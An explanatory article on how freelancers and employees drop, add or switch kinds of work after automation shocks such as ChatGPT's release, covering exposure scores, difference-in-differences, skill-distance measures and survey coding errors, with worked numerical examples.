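# How workers drop and add kinds of work when automation becomes cheaper

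## What a technology shock is, and what it means to drop or add a kind of work

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Usually a machine becomes cheap enough to take over part of a job rather than a whole occupation, and the people who earned their living from that part have to decide whether to keep offering it. Some carry on as before, while others drop the work, take up something else, or leave the market. Economists have studied such moves between occupations for decades, and much of the recent evidence concerns OpenAI's public release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

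That release is an example of a technology shock, a sudden fall in the cost of having a machine do some tasks. A sudden fall gives researchers a date from which to measure workers' reactions. When a cost falls slowly over decades, older workers retire and students choose other courses, and nobody can easily separate reactions to the machine from everything else that changed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, treat the release as a shock from outside the labour market because it came abruptly and few people expected its success. Image generators such as Midjourney also reached the public during the two years they studied, so they set aside jobs with image-related skills to keep the two technologies apart.

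### Tasks and the demand for labour

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a product description. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that one person usually does. In the model most economists of automation now use, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature, likens the tasks to a checklist on an assembly line, where someone or something must do every item because a well-welded chassis does not make up for missing brakes.

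Suppose an online furniture shop pays a writer $20 an hour for product descriptions. Each description takes 45 minutes to draft and 15 minutes to check against the product, so drafting costs $15 and checking costs $5. The shop orders 100 descriptions a month, which takes 100 hours. Then a language model that can draft a description for $1 becomes available. The shop uses the model for drafting and keeps the writer for checking. If it still orders 100 descriptions a month, the writer's monthly hours fall from 100 to 25. This fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over tasks is called the displacement effect.

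Other forces raise the writer's hours again. The writer now finishes four descriptions an hour instead of one, and each costs $6 instead of $20, so the shop may order more. If it orders 200, the writer works 50 hours. Economists call this the productivity effect. Output per worker rises, costs fall, and the extra orders raise demand for the labour that production still needs. The shock may also create new tasks, such as writing the shop's instructions for the model and auditing its output, which might add 20 hours a month. The total would then be 70 hours, compared with 100 before the shock. Checking alone would fill 100 hours only if the shop ordered 400 descriptions.

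Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the standard account of these effects in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their framework, automation always lowers labour's share of the value that firms add, but it can raise or lower the total demand for labour. They apply the framework to American industries and attribute slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

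Economists call it "so-so automation" when a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces. Such a machine can harm workers more than a much cheaper one. If the language model had cost $14 a draft, the shop would still have switched and the writer would still have lost 75 hours. But the price of a description would have fallen only from $20 to $19, and few shops would have ordered more.

The basic model doesn't cover what the writer does next. Economists who use it compare the economy before and after the change, and assume that workers move smoothly into other tasks, perhaps for lower pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, since real workers go through unemployment and often lack the skills open jobs require.

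### Exposure scores

To study how workers react to a shock, researchers first need to know whose work it affects. They measure this with exposure, a score for how far a technology could do or assist an occupation's tasks. Most start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and their importance. Raters judge each task, and the researchers average the ratings, giving important tasks more weight.

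Measures of how much a technology could affect an occupation depend on which kinds of help they count. In one widely used scheme, raters ask whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for a task by at least half. In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, the model might do this for four tasks directly and for three more with extra software built around it. The occupation would then score 0.4 if only direct help counts, 0.7 if software-assisted help counts in full, and 0.55 if software-assisted help counts half.

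The choice of rater also affects exposure scores, and many researchers now use AI models as raters. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports that when three leading models applied the same rules to the same tasks, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

What a technology could do also differs from what people do with it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats potential and observed use as answers to different questions, both useful. The two are only loosely related. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares an exposure score with the AI use that workers reported in a 2024 survey. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation.

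None of these numbers is a forecast of job loss. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, an August 2026 classification from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), sorts occupations from "low" to "very high" by combining three measures of potential with two based on observed use. BLS warns that employment will not necessarily decline in occupations rated high, and that those rated low are not necessarily safe. The scores also go out of date, and the three measures of potential already describe AI as it stood no later than mid-2023.

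### Dropping, adding, staying put and leaving

Exposure describes the work, not how the worker responds. For example, four freelancers who all sold blog articles through an online platform before November 2022 could each have responded differently.

Ana bid for blog articles and speeches before the release, but only for speeches after it. She dropped blog articles, meaning she stopped offering a kind of work she did before the shock.

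Bashir still bids for blog articles, and he has added a kind of work by starting to bid for video editing, which he never did before.

Chen offers blog articles before and after the technology shock. He now drafts them with ChatGPT and finishes in half the time, but he has neither dropped nor added a kind of work.

Dolores stops bidding for any work on the platform, which is called market exit. She may have retired, found a salaried job or moved to a rival website, but nobody can tell which from the platform's records.

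Let *B* be the set of kinds of work a person offered before the shock and *A* the set offered afterwards. The person has dropped any kind of work in *B* but not in *A*, and added any kind in *A* but not in *B*. If *A* equals *B*, the person has neither dropped nor added any. Changing careers ordinarily means both a drop and an add, though the two may come months apart, and Bashir may never drop anything.

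When *A* is empty, the worker has exited. A count that includes these workers would treat everyone who leaves the platform as having dropped every kind of work at once. Liu and colleagues therefore follow only freelancers who placed at least one bid before the release and at least one after it. That left 132,260 people, about 6.7% of the two million who bid at any time in the period, though they placed 60% of the bids. The restriction is sensible, but it means that their results on changes of work describe committed freelancers, since most of the others signed up, bid for a short while and left.

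A writer can respond to a technology shock without dropping or adding a kind of work, for example by bidding half as often or going after better-paid blog articles. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) separates moves between kinds of work from moves between lower-paid and higher-paid contracts. The version published in a journal, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, also treats the amount of bidding as a separate response. If Bashir had taken up newsletters instead of video, whether he had added a kind of work would depend on how finely the researcher divides writing.

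### Net and gross change

Suppose that over a year 100 workers leave writing and 90 enter it. The net change is a loss of 10 workers, but the gross movement is 190. Looking only at the size of the category would therefore miss most of the people who changed what they do.

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023), in *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, use the term "excess" mobility for moves that cancel each other out, of which there are 180 here. They measured it among American employees who lost or left a job, spent at least a month unemployed and found work again between 1983 and 2014. They were not studying any particular technology. About 44% of these workers found work in a different group of jobs, out of 21 broad groups. But in almost every group the net flow was roughly a tenth of the gross flow or less, with management the main exception.

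So a shock could push many people out of writing while the number of writers barely moved. The number can also fall without any more writers leaving than usual. If 100 writers leave in a normal year and 100 newcomers replace them, a fall in newcomers to 90 shrinks the category by 10. Counts of the jobs that clients post are plentiful, but telling these cases apart requires records that follow the same people over time.

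Those records also contain errors that inflate gross movement. In the survey that Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers used, coders classified a person's old and new jobs separately, so the same kind of job could end up under two headings. The two economists estimate that a worker who stayed in the same group had about a 20% chance of being recorded as a mover. Their 44% figure corrects for this.

### Difference-in-differences

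Freelancers drop and add kinds of work every year, with or without a new machine. To isolate the part due to a shock, researchers use difference-in-differences, a comparison of the change among exposed workers with the change among less exposed workers over the same period. Four numbers are enough to show the method. These are invented figures for the bids that freelancers place each month in two markets:

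| Market | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing (exposed) | 20,000 | 12,000 | −8,000 |
| Video editing (less exposed) | 18,000 | 15,000 | −3,000 |

Bids for writing fell by 8,000. Bids for video editing also fell, by 3,000, perhaps because the economy slowed. Writing would presumably have lost about 3,000 bids even without the release, so the release's estimated effect on writing is the remaining drop of 5,000.

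With many markets and many months, researchers fit an equation that does the same subtraction. The version that Liu and colleagues use is

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(Treatᵢ × Postₜ) + uᵢ + Tₜ + εᵢₜ

where Y is the outcome in market *i* and month *t*. Treat marks the exposed markets and Post marks the months after the release. The term u absorbs whatever is permanently different about a market, T absorbs whatever happened to all markets in that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₁ plays the part of the −5,000. Liu and colleagues grouped jobs into 1,083 small markets by the skills that clients asked for, and classed 917 of them as exposed, which left at most 166 for comparison.

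The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. If clients were already losing interest in blogs, and writing would have lost 6,000 bids anyway, then the true effect in the table is −2,000. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before the shock. Sometimes they did not. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, employment in highly exposed occupations had already diverged from the rest in 2020 and 2021, when professional work went remote during the pandemic. The estimated link between exposure and employment was 0.94 in 2020 and 0.56 in 2021, compared with an average of −0.35 before 2020. A later return to normal would look just like job loss caused by AI, so the paper warns against reading its employment estimate that way.

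Workers who add new kinds of work may also spread the shock to the comparison group. If 2,000 of the 15,000 later bids for video editing came from writers like Bashir, then without them video editing would have fallen by 5,000 instead of 3,000, and the estimate for writing would be −3,000 instead of −5,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and present their market-level results as relative changes between more and less exposed markets. Most estimates of this kind should be read the same way, because the subtraction removes any effect the shock had equally on both groups.

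The result also depends on who counts as exposed. When *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* replaced one AI model's ratings with another's, the estimated effect across counties went from clearly negative to slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from freelance platforms

On a site such as Upwork or Freelancer.com, a client posts a job and tags it with the skills it needs. Freelancers send bids with their qualifications and a price, and the client picks one. Each bid is a dated record of work that a particular person was willing to do, which is more detail than surveys of employees provide. Freelancers choose which jobs to bid on, so a change in someone's bids is that person's own decision. Liu and colleagues had data on 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023, and on the bids for them.

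Platforms also react quickly because contracts are short and regulation is light. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) points out that a client can buy one component of a larger role, or post a kind of work that has only just emerged, without redesigning anybody's job.

A writer who starts bidding for web development jobs has added that kind of work in the sense used here, even if no client ever hires her. A study that counts bids will therefore find more additions than one that counts completed contracts.

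It is much less certain how far any of this applies to employees. Platforms cover a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work done in teams. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork and use data from both companies, say that neither dataset represents the labour market as a whole. The platforms' mix of workers and jobs is also unusual. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that 28% of the freelancers in its 2019 Freelancer.com data were from India, and that clients on the site mainly hire for software, writing, data entry and design. Language models do much of this work well.

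The direction of the bias is hard to determine. Platform studies probably overstate how fast people drop a kind of work, because a freelancer can do so overnight by no longer bidding for it, whereas an employee needs a manager's agreement or a new job. The studies could understate how fast people add work, because an employer may move a worker to new tasks and pay for the training, while a freelancer has to find both the time and the first client alone.

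### Two meanings of displacement

Economists use "displacement" for two things. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks from workers, and demand for labour falls. A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job involuntarily. BLS counts people as displaced if they are aged 20 or over and lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift.

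Displaced labour and displaced workers can each occur without the other. If the furniture shop's writer were a salaried employee, the shop might hand the drafting to the model and ask her to run its catalogue instead. The model would then have displaced 75 hours of labour but no worker. A warehouse hand whose employer moves to another state is a displaced worker, even though no machine took over the work. The BLS definition covers only wage and salary workers, so a freelancer who loses every client to ChatGPT is not counted.

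## Entering a new specialisation and changing broad category

Freelance platforms and statistical offices both classify work at several levels, so a person can appear to change their kind of work at one level but not at another. Upwork splits broad categories, such as writing, sales and marketing, and web development, into subcategories and then into narrower specialities. The US census gives every occupation a three-digit code, and researchers merge these codes into two-digit and one-digit groups. *Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025), for example, uses 333 occupations at its narrowest level and 13 groups at its broadest.

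A specialisation is a narrow kind of work within a broad category, such as blog articles within writing. Suppose Elena, a freelancer, places 100 bids in the months before a technology shock and 100 in the months after it:

| Specialisation | Broad category | Bids before | Bids after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blog articles | Writing | 60 | 0 |
| Advertising copy | Writing | 40 | 30 |
| Editing AI text | Writing | 0 | 50 |
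| Web pages | Web development | 0 | 20 |

By specialisation, Elena's 200 bids show three changes, because she has dropped blog articles and added editing AI text and web pages. By broad category, they show only one. She has added web development but dropped nothing, because she still bids for writing. To ignore occasional bids, a researcher might count a category only if it holds at least 25% of a worker's bids. Web development holds 20% of Elena's, so she would appear not to have changed category at all.

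Specialisations and broad categories are useful for different questions. If a language model can write advertising copy as well as blog articles, a writer who moves from one to the other is still competing with it, and she may need to change broad category to avoid that competition. But a researcher who looked only at broad categories would miss that 70 of Elena's 100 later bids are for work she didn't offer a few months earlier.

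American employees who entered a new specialisation have usually changed broad occupational category too. Kambourov and Manovskii (2004), in *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States*, followed male heads of household aged 23 to 61 from 1968 to 1993, excluding the self-employed and government workers. In an average year, about 17% of these men changed occupation at the narrow three-digit level, 15% at the two-digit level and 13% at the broad one-digit level. Almost 70% of the three-digit changes were also one-digit changes.

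Freelancers seem to make smaller changes. *Career Paths in Online Labor Markets* (Seifried, Jurowetzki and Kretschmer, 2020) covers 74,516 Upwork freelancers who each completed at least ten jobs between 2004 and 2017. They often moved among the site's 89 subcategories, but mostly between related ones. Neither study concerns a particular technology, and both end before ChatGPT, so they describe how people ordinarily moved between kinds of work.

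### Angular distance

A count of drops and adds gives Elena's 20 bids for web pages the same weight as her 50 bids for editing. It also treats every move as equally long. To measure how far a worker has moved, researchers use skill distance, a number for how different two occupations or two mixes of work are. One common version is the angle between two lists of numbers:

d(x, y) = arccos[ (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ]

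Here x is the list of Elena's bids before the shock, and y is the list after it. The dot product x · y multiplies the two entries for each kind of work and adds up the results. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

By specialisation, x is (60, 40, 0, 0) and y is (0, 30, 50, 20), in the order of the table. Only advertising copy appears in both lists, so the dot product is 40 × 30 = 1,200. The lengths are about 72.1 and 61.6. Dividing 1,200 by their product gives 0.27, which is the cosine of an angle of about 74 degrees. By broad category, x is (100, 0) and y is (80, 20). The dot product is 8,000, the lengths are 100 and about 82.5, the ratio is 0.97 and the angle is about 14 degrees. Bid counts can't be negative, so the angle always lies between 0 degrees, for identical mixes, and 90 degrees, for mixes with nothing in common.

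Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Labor-Market Adjustment to Technological Change*, apply the formula to occupations instead of bids, following Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) and Cortes and Gallipoli (2018). Each number in their lists is the share of an occupation's job advertisements that mention a given skill, so the distances between occupations can change from year to year. Seifried and colleagues report one minus the cosine instead of the angle. On that scale, Elena has moved 0.73 by specialisation and 0.03 by broad category.

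The angle depends only on proportions. This suits Dupuy and colleagues, who compare the composition of skills and not how intensively an occupation uses them. When applied to a worker, though, the angle can miss a large loss of work. If Elena had gone from 60 blog articles and 40 pieces of advertising copy to 6 and 4, the angle would be zero, even though she would have lost nine tenths of her work.

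A list of specialisations also puts each one at a right angle to all the others, so it treats them all as equally different. If Elena's 50 new bids had been for legal advice instead of editing, the angle would still be 74 degrees. Researchers can capture how similar specialisations are by describing each one by its skills. Suppose blog articles need drafting and checking in a ratio of three to one, editing AI text needs them in a ratio of one to three, and web pages need only programming. Blog articles are then 53 degrees from editing and 90 degrees from web pages.

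Seifried and colleagues compared subcategories by how often the same freelancers combine them. Graphic design and photography, which often occur together, have a cosine of 0.95 (an angle of about 17 degrees), while graphic design and game development have a cosine of 0.53 (about 58 degrees).

Even a good measure of skills leaves out much of what makes a move hard. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues sorted possible moves between occupations into 15 bins by the distance between their tasks, and the move from nurse to physician fell in the closest bin. They point out that this doesn't make the switch easy. A nurse needs years of training and a licence to become a physician. The distance is also the same in both directions, although a physician would face different obstacles in becoming a nurse.

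The distance also leaves out pay, so a move that halves a worker's income can be as short as one that doubles it. It leaves out reputation as well. Elena's reviews come from people who bought blog articles, and a client who wants a web page may not trust them. Seifried and colleagues cite Leung (2014), who found that clients on a freelance platform preferred applicants who had moved in small steps between similar jobs to those who had made large jumps and to those who had never moved. A short move may therefore help a freelancer's reputation, while a long one may damage it.

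Some studies count changes in a worker's main specialisation. Yiu and colleagues use Upwork data that cover 312,143 freelancers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They record a change when the most common specialisation among a freelancer's bids differs from that of the previous three months. Elena's move from mostly blog articles to mostly editing would count. So would a move from 51 blog articles and 49 pieces of advertising copy to 49 and 51, a turn of about 2 degrees. A move from 100 blog articles to 55 blog articles and 45 web pages would not count, although it is a turn of 39 degrees. Yiu and colleagues also calculate the cosine between each freelancer's current and earlier bids, which would distinguish the last two moves.

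### Correcting a machine's translation

Translators faced something like Elena's situation before generative AI. As machine translation improved, clients began sending them machine drafts to correct, a job known as post-editing, instead of texts to translate. A translator who used to translate German contracts and now corrects machine translations of them has stayed in the same broad category. But if the classification lists post-editing separately, she has dropped one specialisation and added another.

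Post-editing is arguably the translator's old work at a lower price. The client still wants an accurate contract in English, and to catch a mistake in a sentence that reads well, the translator must understand the German about as thoroughly as if she were translating it herself. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how clients price post-editing as a discount on translation from scratch, even though repairing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care. Rajpal argues that the market treats correction as something almost anyone can do, which removes the premium for expertise. On this view, classifying post-editing under a new heading hides the translator's pay cut.

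A lower price per word doesn't necessarily mean lower pay per hour, however. Suppose the translator used to translate 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word, earning $50 an hour. If post-editing pays 6 cents a word, she has to correct about 833 words an hour to earn as much. She earns $60 an hour if she corrects 1,000 words, but only $42 if she corrects 700. Her hourly pay therefore depends on how good the machine's draft is and how large a discount the client demands.

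Rajpal also argues that correcting drafts deskills people because they no longer practise writing or translating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-editing is the same work, since translators doing the same work would keep the same skills. Both claims can be true only if post-editing relies on translators' existing knowledge without exercising all of it. That seems plausible, but it means that more than the price of the work has changed.

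In the *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025*, translators who did more post-editing reported a worse fit with their job, less control and less fair pay, but also more enjoyment of post-editing. Translators who like post-editing may accept more of it, so the survey can't show whether post-editing caused these differences. Post-editing also hasn't replaced translation everywhere. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites interviews with experts at the high-priced end of the market, where researchers found much less post-editing than they had expected. A translator may therefore be able to drop low-paid work and compete for better-paid translation.

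Rajpal sees the same shift in writing and software, where clients let AI produce a first draft and then hire a freelancer to correct it for less than original work used to pay. The evidence on freelancers is weaker than the evidence on translation, because it comes partly from interviews in an unfinished study. Earlier Upwork research cited by Chin and colleagues, however, found growing demand for complex services that include reviewing and correcting AI output, while simple tasks done with AI became more common but less lucrative.

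If editing AI text is just blog writing at a lower price, both belong under one heading. Elena's bids would then go from 60 blog articles, 40 pieces of advertising copy and no web pages to 50, 30 and 20. She would have dropped no specialisation and added one, web pages, and the angle would fall from 74 degrees to 19.

It seems better to keep the headings separate, as Chin and colleagues do when they treat AI content writing as its own specialisation, because merging them would hide a change in people's daily work. It also seems better to report hourly earnings alongside the move, since a pay cut would otherwise look like a successful career change.

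### Building websites with AI, and changing job titles

Suppose Elena can't program, but builds web pages by describing them to an AI system and checking the results in her browser. She has still added web development to the kinds of work she offers, and a client who wants a page may not care who wrote the code. But the skills she uses may have barely changed. Seifried and colleagues found freelancers like her long before ChatGPT, and call them "skill experts" because they use one skill across many categories of task. A skill distance based on job advertisements for programmers would overstate how much Elena had to learn, though it might be a better guide to what she would need to know if the page broke and the AI couldn't repair it.

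Some workers use AI for another occupation's tasks, though this is different from offering those tasks to clients. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, sorted more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight occupation groups, including marketing, design and engineering. About 61.5% of the messages concerned generic work, such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. That share was 53% among marketers and 75% among designers.

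These figures show that many people now try tasks outside their occupation, but not that they have taken up a new kind of work. A marketer who asks ChatGPT how to repair the company's website may never do so again. Chin and Richmond leave open whether such use will permanently change people's responsibilities, and note that specialists may still be needed for expert judgment and review. For a freelancer, a bid or a new service on her profile is much better evidence that she has added a kind of work than a message to a chatbot.

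Some work is new only because it combines existing tasks. Chin and colleagues divided Upwork job posts into more than 400 standard tasks and looked for pairs that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. These rare pairs made up 8.4% of all pairs in an average AI-related post, compared with 2.4% in other posts. In 98.6% of the rare pairs in AI-related posts, both tasks had individually appeared in at least 200 earlier posts. A freelancer who used to sell two such tasks separately and now sells them together may have entered a market that hardly existed before, even though she has added no new task from the list.

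A new job title with the same tasks is the easiest case to decide. If a "content writer" renames herself an "AI content strategist" and goes on writing the same newsletters, she has neither dropped nor added a kind of work. A researcher who saw only the titles would probably record a move. Yiu and colleagues record AI-related keywords in freelancers' profiles separately from changes in the work they bid for. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and assume that the work hasn't changed because the title hasn't. Chin and Richmond cite Atalay and colleagues (2020), who found that much of the long-run change in people's tasks took place within job titles.

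### Coding errors in surveys

Studies of employees usually rely on surveys, in which coders turn people's descriptions of their jobs into occupation codes. Inconsistent coding makes some people appear to have changed occupation when they haven't.

Mathiowetz (1992), as summarised by Kambourov and Manovskii, studied such errors by comparing what employees of a large company told interviewers about their jobs with the company's own records. Coders who looked at the two descriptions side by side judged that 12.7% of the pairs could not belong to the same three-digit occupation. When they coded each description separately, the codes differed in 48.2% of cases, and in 24.3% even with one-digit groups. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the coding rather than from what people had said.

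Kambourov and Manovskii found the same problem in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. Its original coders handled each year separately. In the 1990s, the survey's staff recoded the archived written answers, going through all of one person's years before starting on the next person. For 1976 to 1980, the original codes implied that about 27% of men changed two-digit occupation each year, while the new codes implied about 14% from the same answers. The new codes are more believable because 80% of the changes they show coincided with a new employer or position, compared with 56% under the old ones.

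One wrong code usually produces two false moves, one out of the true occupation and one back into it. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues estimate that coders assign the wrong one-digit group about 10% of the time. At that rate, they code both of a worker's interviews correctly only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which explains the 20% chance of a false move mentioned earlier.

They arrived at the 10% by using changes in the design of two American surveys. Until 1994, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the main monthly survey of employment, asked everyone to describe their job afresh each month. After that, they asked only people who reported a new employer or new activities, and carried the old occupation code forward for everyone else. Measured monthly changes of occupation fell by more than 80%. Since people hadn't suddenly stopped changing occupations, nearly all of the moves that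 disappeared must have been false. The three economists matched these moves to particular pairs of occupations to estimate how often coders confused each pair.

The correction matters less for people who have actually changed jobs. Among all workers, it lowers the share who change three-digit occupation each year from about 45% to 22%. Among unemployed people who find work, it lowers the share only from nearly two thirds to about 55%. Displaced workers mostly belong to this second group, so their high rate of occupational change is not just an artefact. But the new survey design doesn't prevent errors in their records, because people with a new employer still have to describe the job from the beginning.

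Error rates also differ between occupations. Coders put 93% of professionals in the right one-digit group but only 79% of labourers, and they mistake 5% of labourers for machine operators. An uncorrected survey could therefore seem to show labourers becoming machine operators when their jobs had not changed.

Measuring moves by skill distance reduces the effect of occupational coding errors only a little, even though coders tend to confuse similar occupations and a false move between them would be short. Speer (2016), in *How bad is occupational coding error?*, found that uncorrected errors inflate the usual rate of occupational mobility by about 90%, and still inflate it by 75% when moves are measured by the tasks involved.

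Even the direction of change over time can depend on the method. Vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2022), in *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, compared two ways of measuring moves between occupations in that survey: asking people to recall an earlier job, and linking their answers from different interviews. The two methods gave different levels and trends. After allowing for error in both, vom Lehn and colleagues estimate that occupational mobility has been falling, especially since 2000.

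Platform records don't depend on interviews, but platforms sometimes rename their categories. Upwork reorganised its writing categories in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Robert Y (2022), replying for Upwork on its user forum, apologised because the update had put some freelancers' profiles into specialities that didn't quite describe their work. One technical writer was listed under web writing. A researcher who compared the labels from before and after would have recorded a drop and an add for a freelancer who had changed nothing. Researchers can avoid this error by applying one list of categories to the whole period, as Chin and colleagues do with their standard tasks.

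### False drops when workers bid less

Workers who place fewer bids can also seem to drop work that they still offer. Suppose each of a writer's bids has a 10% chance of being for translation, and this never changes. The chance that none of her next 20 bids is for translation is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If she places only 9 bids, the chance is 0.9⁹, or 39%. A study that counts every absence as a drop would then have a 39% chance of wrongly recording that she had abandoned translation.

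Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this error if the shock itself reduces bidding, and Liu and colleagues found that bids fell after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose 100 exposed and 100 less exposed freelancers each have a sideline that takes 10% of their bids, and nobody changes what they offer. Before the shock, everyone places 20 bids in each period, and about 12 people in each group seem to drop the sideline. After the shock, the less exposed freelancers still place 20 bids, but the exposed ones place only 9, so about 39 of them seem to drop the sideline, compared with 12 of the others. Difference-in-differences would wrongly estimate that the shock caused 27 exposed freelancers to drop their sideline.

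When freelancers place few bids, those bids may not show the new kinds of work they have added. If a freelancer exposed to automation starts giving 10% of her bids to web pages, there is a 39% chance that none of her next 9 bids will be for one. Exposed workers can therefore appear to be moving into fewer kinds of work when they are only working less.

Measures of concentration have the same weakness. A common one squares the share of a worker's bids in each kind of work and adds up the results, so 1 means a single kind of work and lower scores mean more variety. Someone who divides bids evenly among five kinds has a true score of 0.2, but chance raises the average score to 0.24 in samples of 20 bids and 0.29 in samples of 9.

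A minimum share, such as the 25% rule that excluded Elena's web pages, stops researchers from counting the loss of small sidelines. But if a category makes up 25% of a worker's bids in the long run, it will fall below 25% in about 41% of samples of 20 bids, so the worker can seem to leave the category and return without changing anything.

Comparing equal numbers of bids from before and after the shock is safer, as is waiting until people have placed more bids. A freelancer who places 9 bids a month places 27 in three months, and the chance of missing a sideline that makes up 10% of their bids falls to about 6%. The true chance is probably higher, because people often send several similar bids in one sitting, so 27 bids carry less information than 27 separate decisions would. But a longer wait makes it harder to tell when a worker moved, and therefore whether the shock came first.

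## Why and how workers drop exposed work

A freelancer who decides whether to drop a kind of work has to compare the next bid for it with a bid for something else. Most bids fail, so a bid is worth the chance of winning times what the contract would leave after paying for the worker's own time:

expected return per bid = p × (f − h × v)

Here p is the chance of winning, f is the fee, h is the number of hours the job takes, and v is the value of an hour to the worker. Suppose Farah, a freelance writer, values an hour at $20. These are invented figures for her choices before and after a technology shock:

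| Kind of work | Chance of winning | Fee | Hours | Expected return per bid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing, before | 10% | $200 | 5 | $10.00 |
| Writing, after | 7% | $160 | 2 | $8.40 |
| Web development | 8% | $400 | 10 | $16.00, less the cost of learning |

The shock cuts Farah's fee by 20% and her chance of winning by 30%. But a language model lets her finish in two hours instead of five, so the return on a bid falls by only 16%. Workers may therefore keep bidding for exposed work while demand for it shrinks.

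Web development looks better, but Farah would have to learn it first. If learning takes 50 hours, it costs her $1,000, or $10 a bid over 100 expected bids. A bid for web work is then worth $6, so she stays in writing. If learning takes only 15 hours, it costs $3 a bid, a bid for web work is worth $13, and she moves.

Farah should move if learning costs less than $7.60 a bid. Before the shock, the limit was $6, so the fall in the return to writing changes the decision only for writers whose learning cost is between $6 and $7.60. Cheaper learning can have a larger effect. A model that helps people program might cut the cost from $10 to $3 a bid, which would have made Farah move even if the return to writing had never fallen.

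The calculation also depends on the expected course of the decline and the choices of other workers. *Death of a technical skill* (Horton, 2022) lists both as likely influences, along with a worker's career horizon, ability, existing skills and switching costs. If Farah expects writing to fall to $4 a bid, she should move even if the learning cost is $10. But if so many writers move that the chance of winning web work falls from 8% to 5%, she should stay even if the learning cost is $3.

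Higher fees can attract enough competitors to cancel the benefit to workers. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that jobs involving generative AI on a freelance market had a median minimum budget 1.42 times that of other jobs, but drew 1.88 times as many bids. If the chance of winning falls in proportion to the number of bids, the expected fee per bid is about a quarter lower for the generative AI jobs.

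Farah may also bid for fewer jobs. If each bid costs her $9 in time and platform charges, an ordinary writing job was worth bidding for before the shock but is no longer worth it afterwards. She might then bid only for unusually good writing jobs, without dropping writing or adding another kind of work.

### How much demand fell

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Competition for the remaining jobs increased.

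Liu and colleagues estimate a relative fall in exposed markets of 22.1% for job posts and 16.8% for bids. That is about 7% more bids per job, so the average chance of winning fell by about 6%, much less than in Farah's case. With a 9.4% chance instead of 7%, Farah's return would have been about $11.20 a bid, more than before the shock. But she would still have had fewer jobs to bid for, and if her 100 bids became 78, her total return would have fallen from $1,000 to about $875. A writer in that position has no reason to drop writing, but she has spare time to add something else.

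Averages for a broad category of work hide large differences between specialisations. *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a summary by the research institute CSH of a study of more than three million job posts, reports that demand for "About Us" pages fell by 50%. Demand for translation fell by about 30% for Western languages and 20% for other languages. A writer who relied on "About Us" pages for income had good reason to drop them, but not necessarily to give up other writing work.

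Individual freelancers' losses look smaller. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public job histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare people in writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly contracts fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Their chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level. Designers had almost identical losses after image generators appeared in 2022.

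These figures describe people who stayed in one occupation. Hui and colleagues kept only freelancers who offered a single occupation, which they identified from April 2023 profiles. Their sample excludes writers who had added web development by then, and counts those who had switched to it completely as web developers. It also excludes writers who had closed their accounts.

Hui and colleagues found no sign that past earnings, ratings or a "Top Rated" badge reduced freelancers' losses, and weak evidence that top freelancers lost more. One possible reason is that AI helps weaker writers most, which narrows the gap between them and stronger writers. Another is that top freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

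### Translators and web developers

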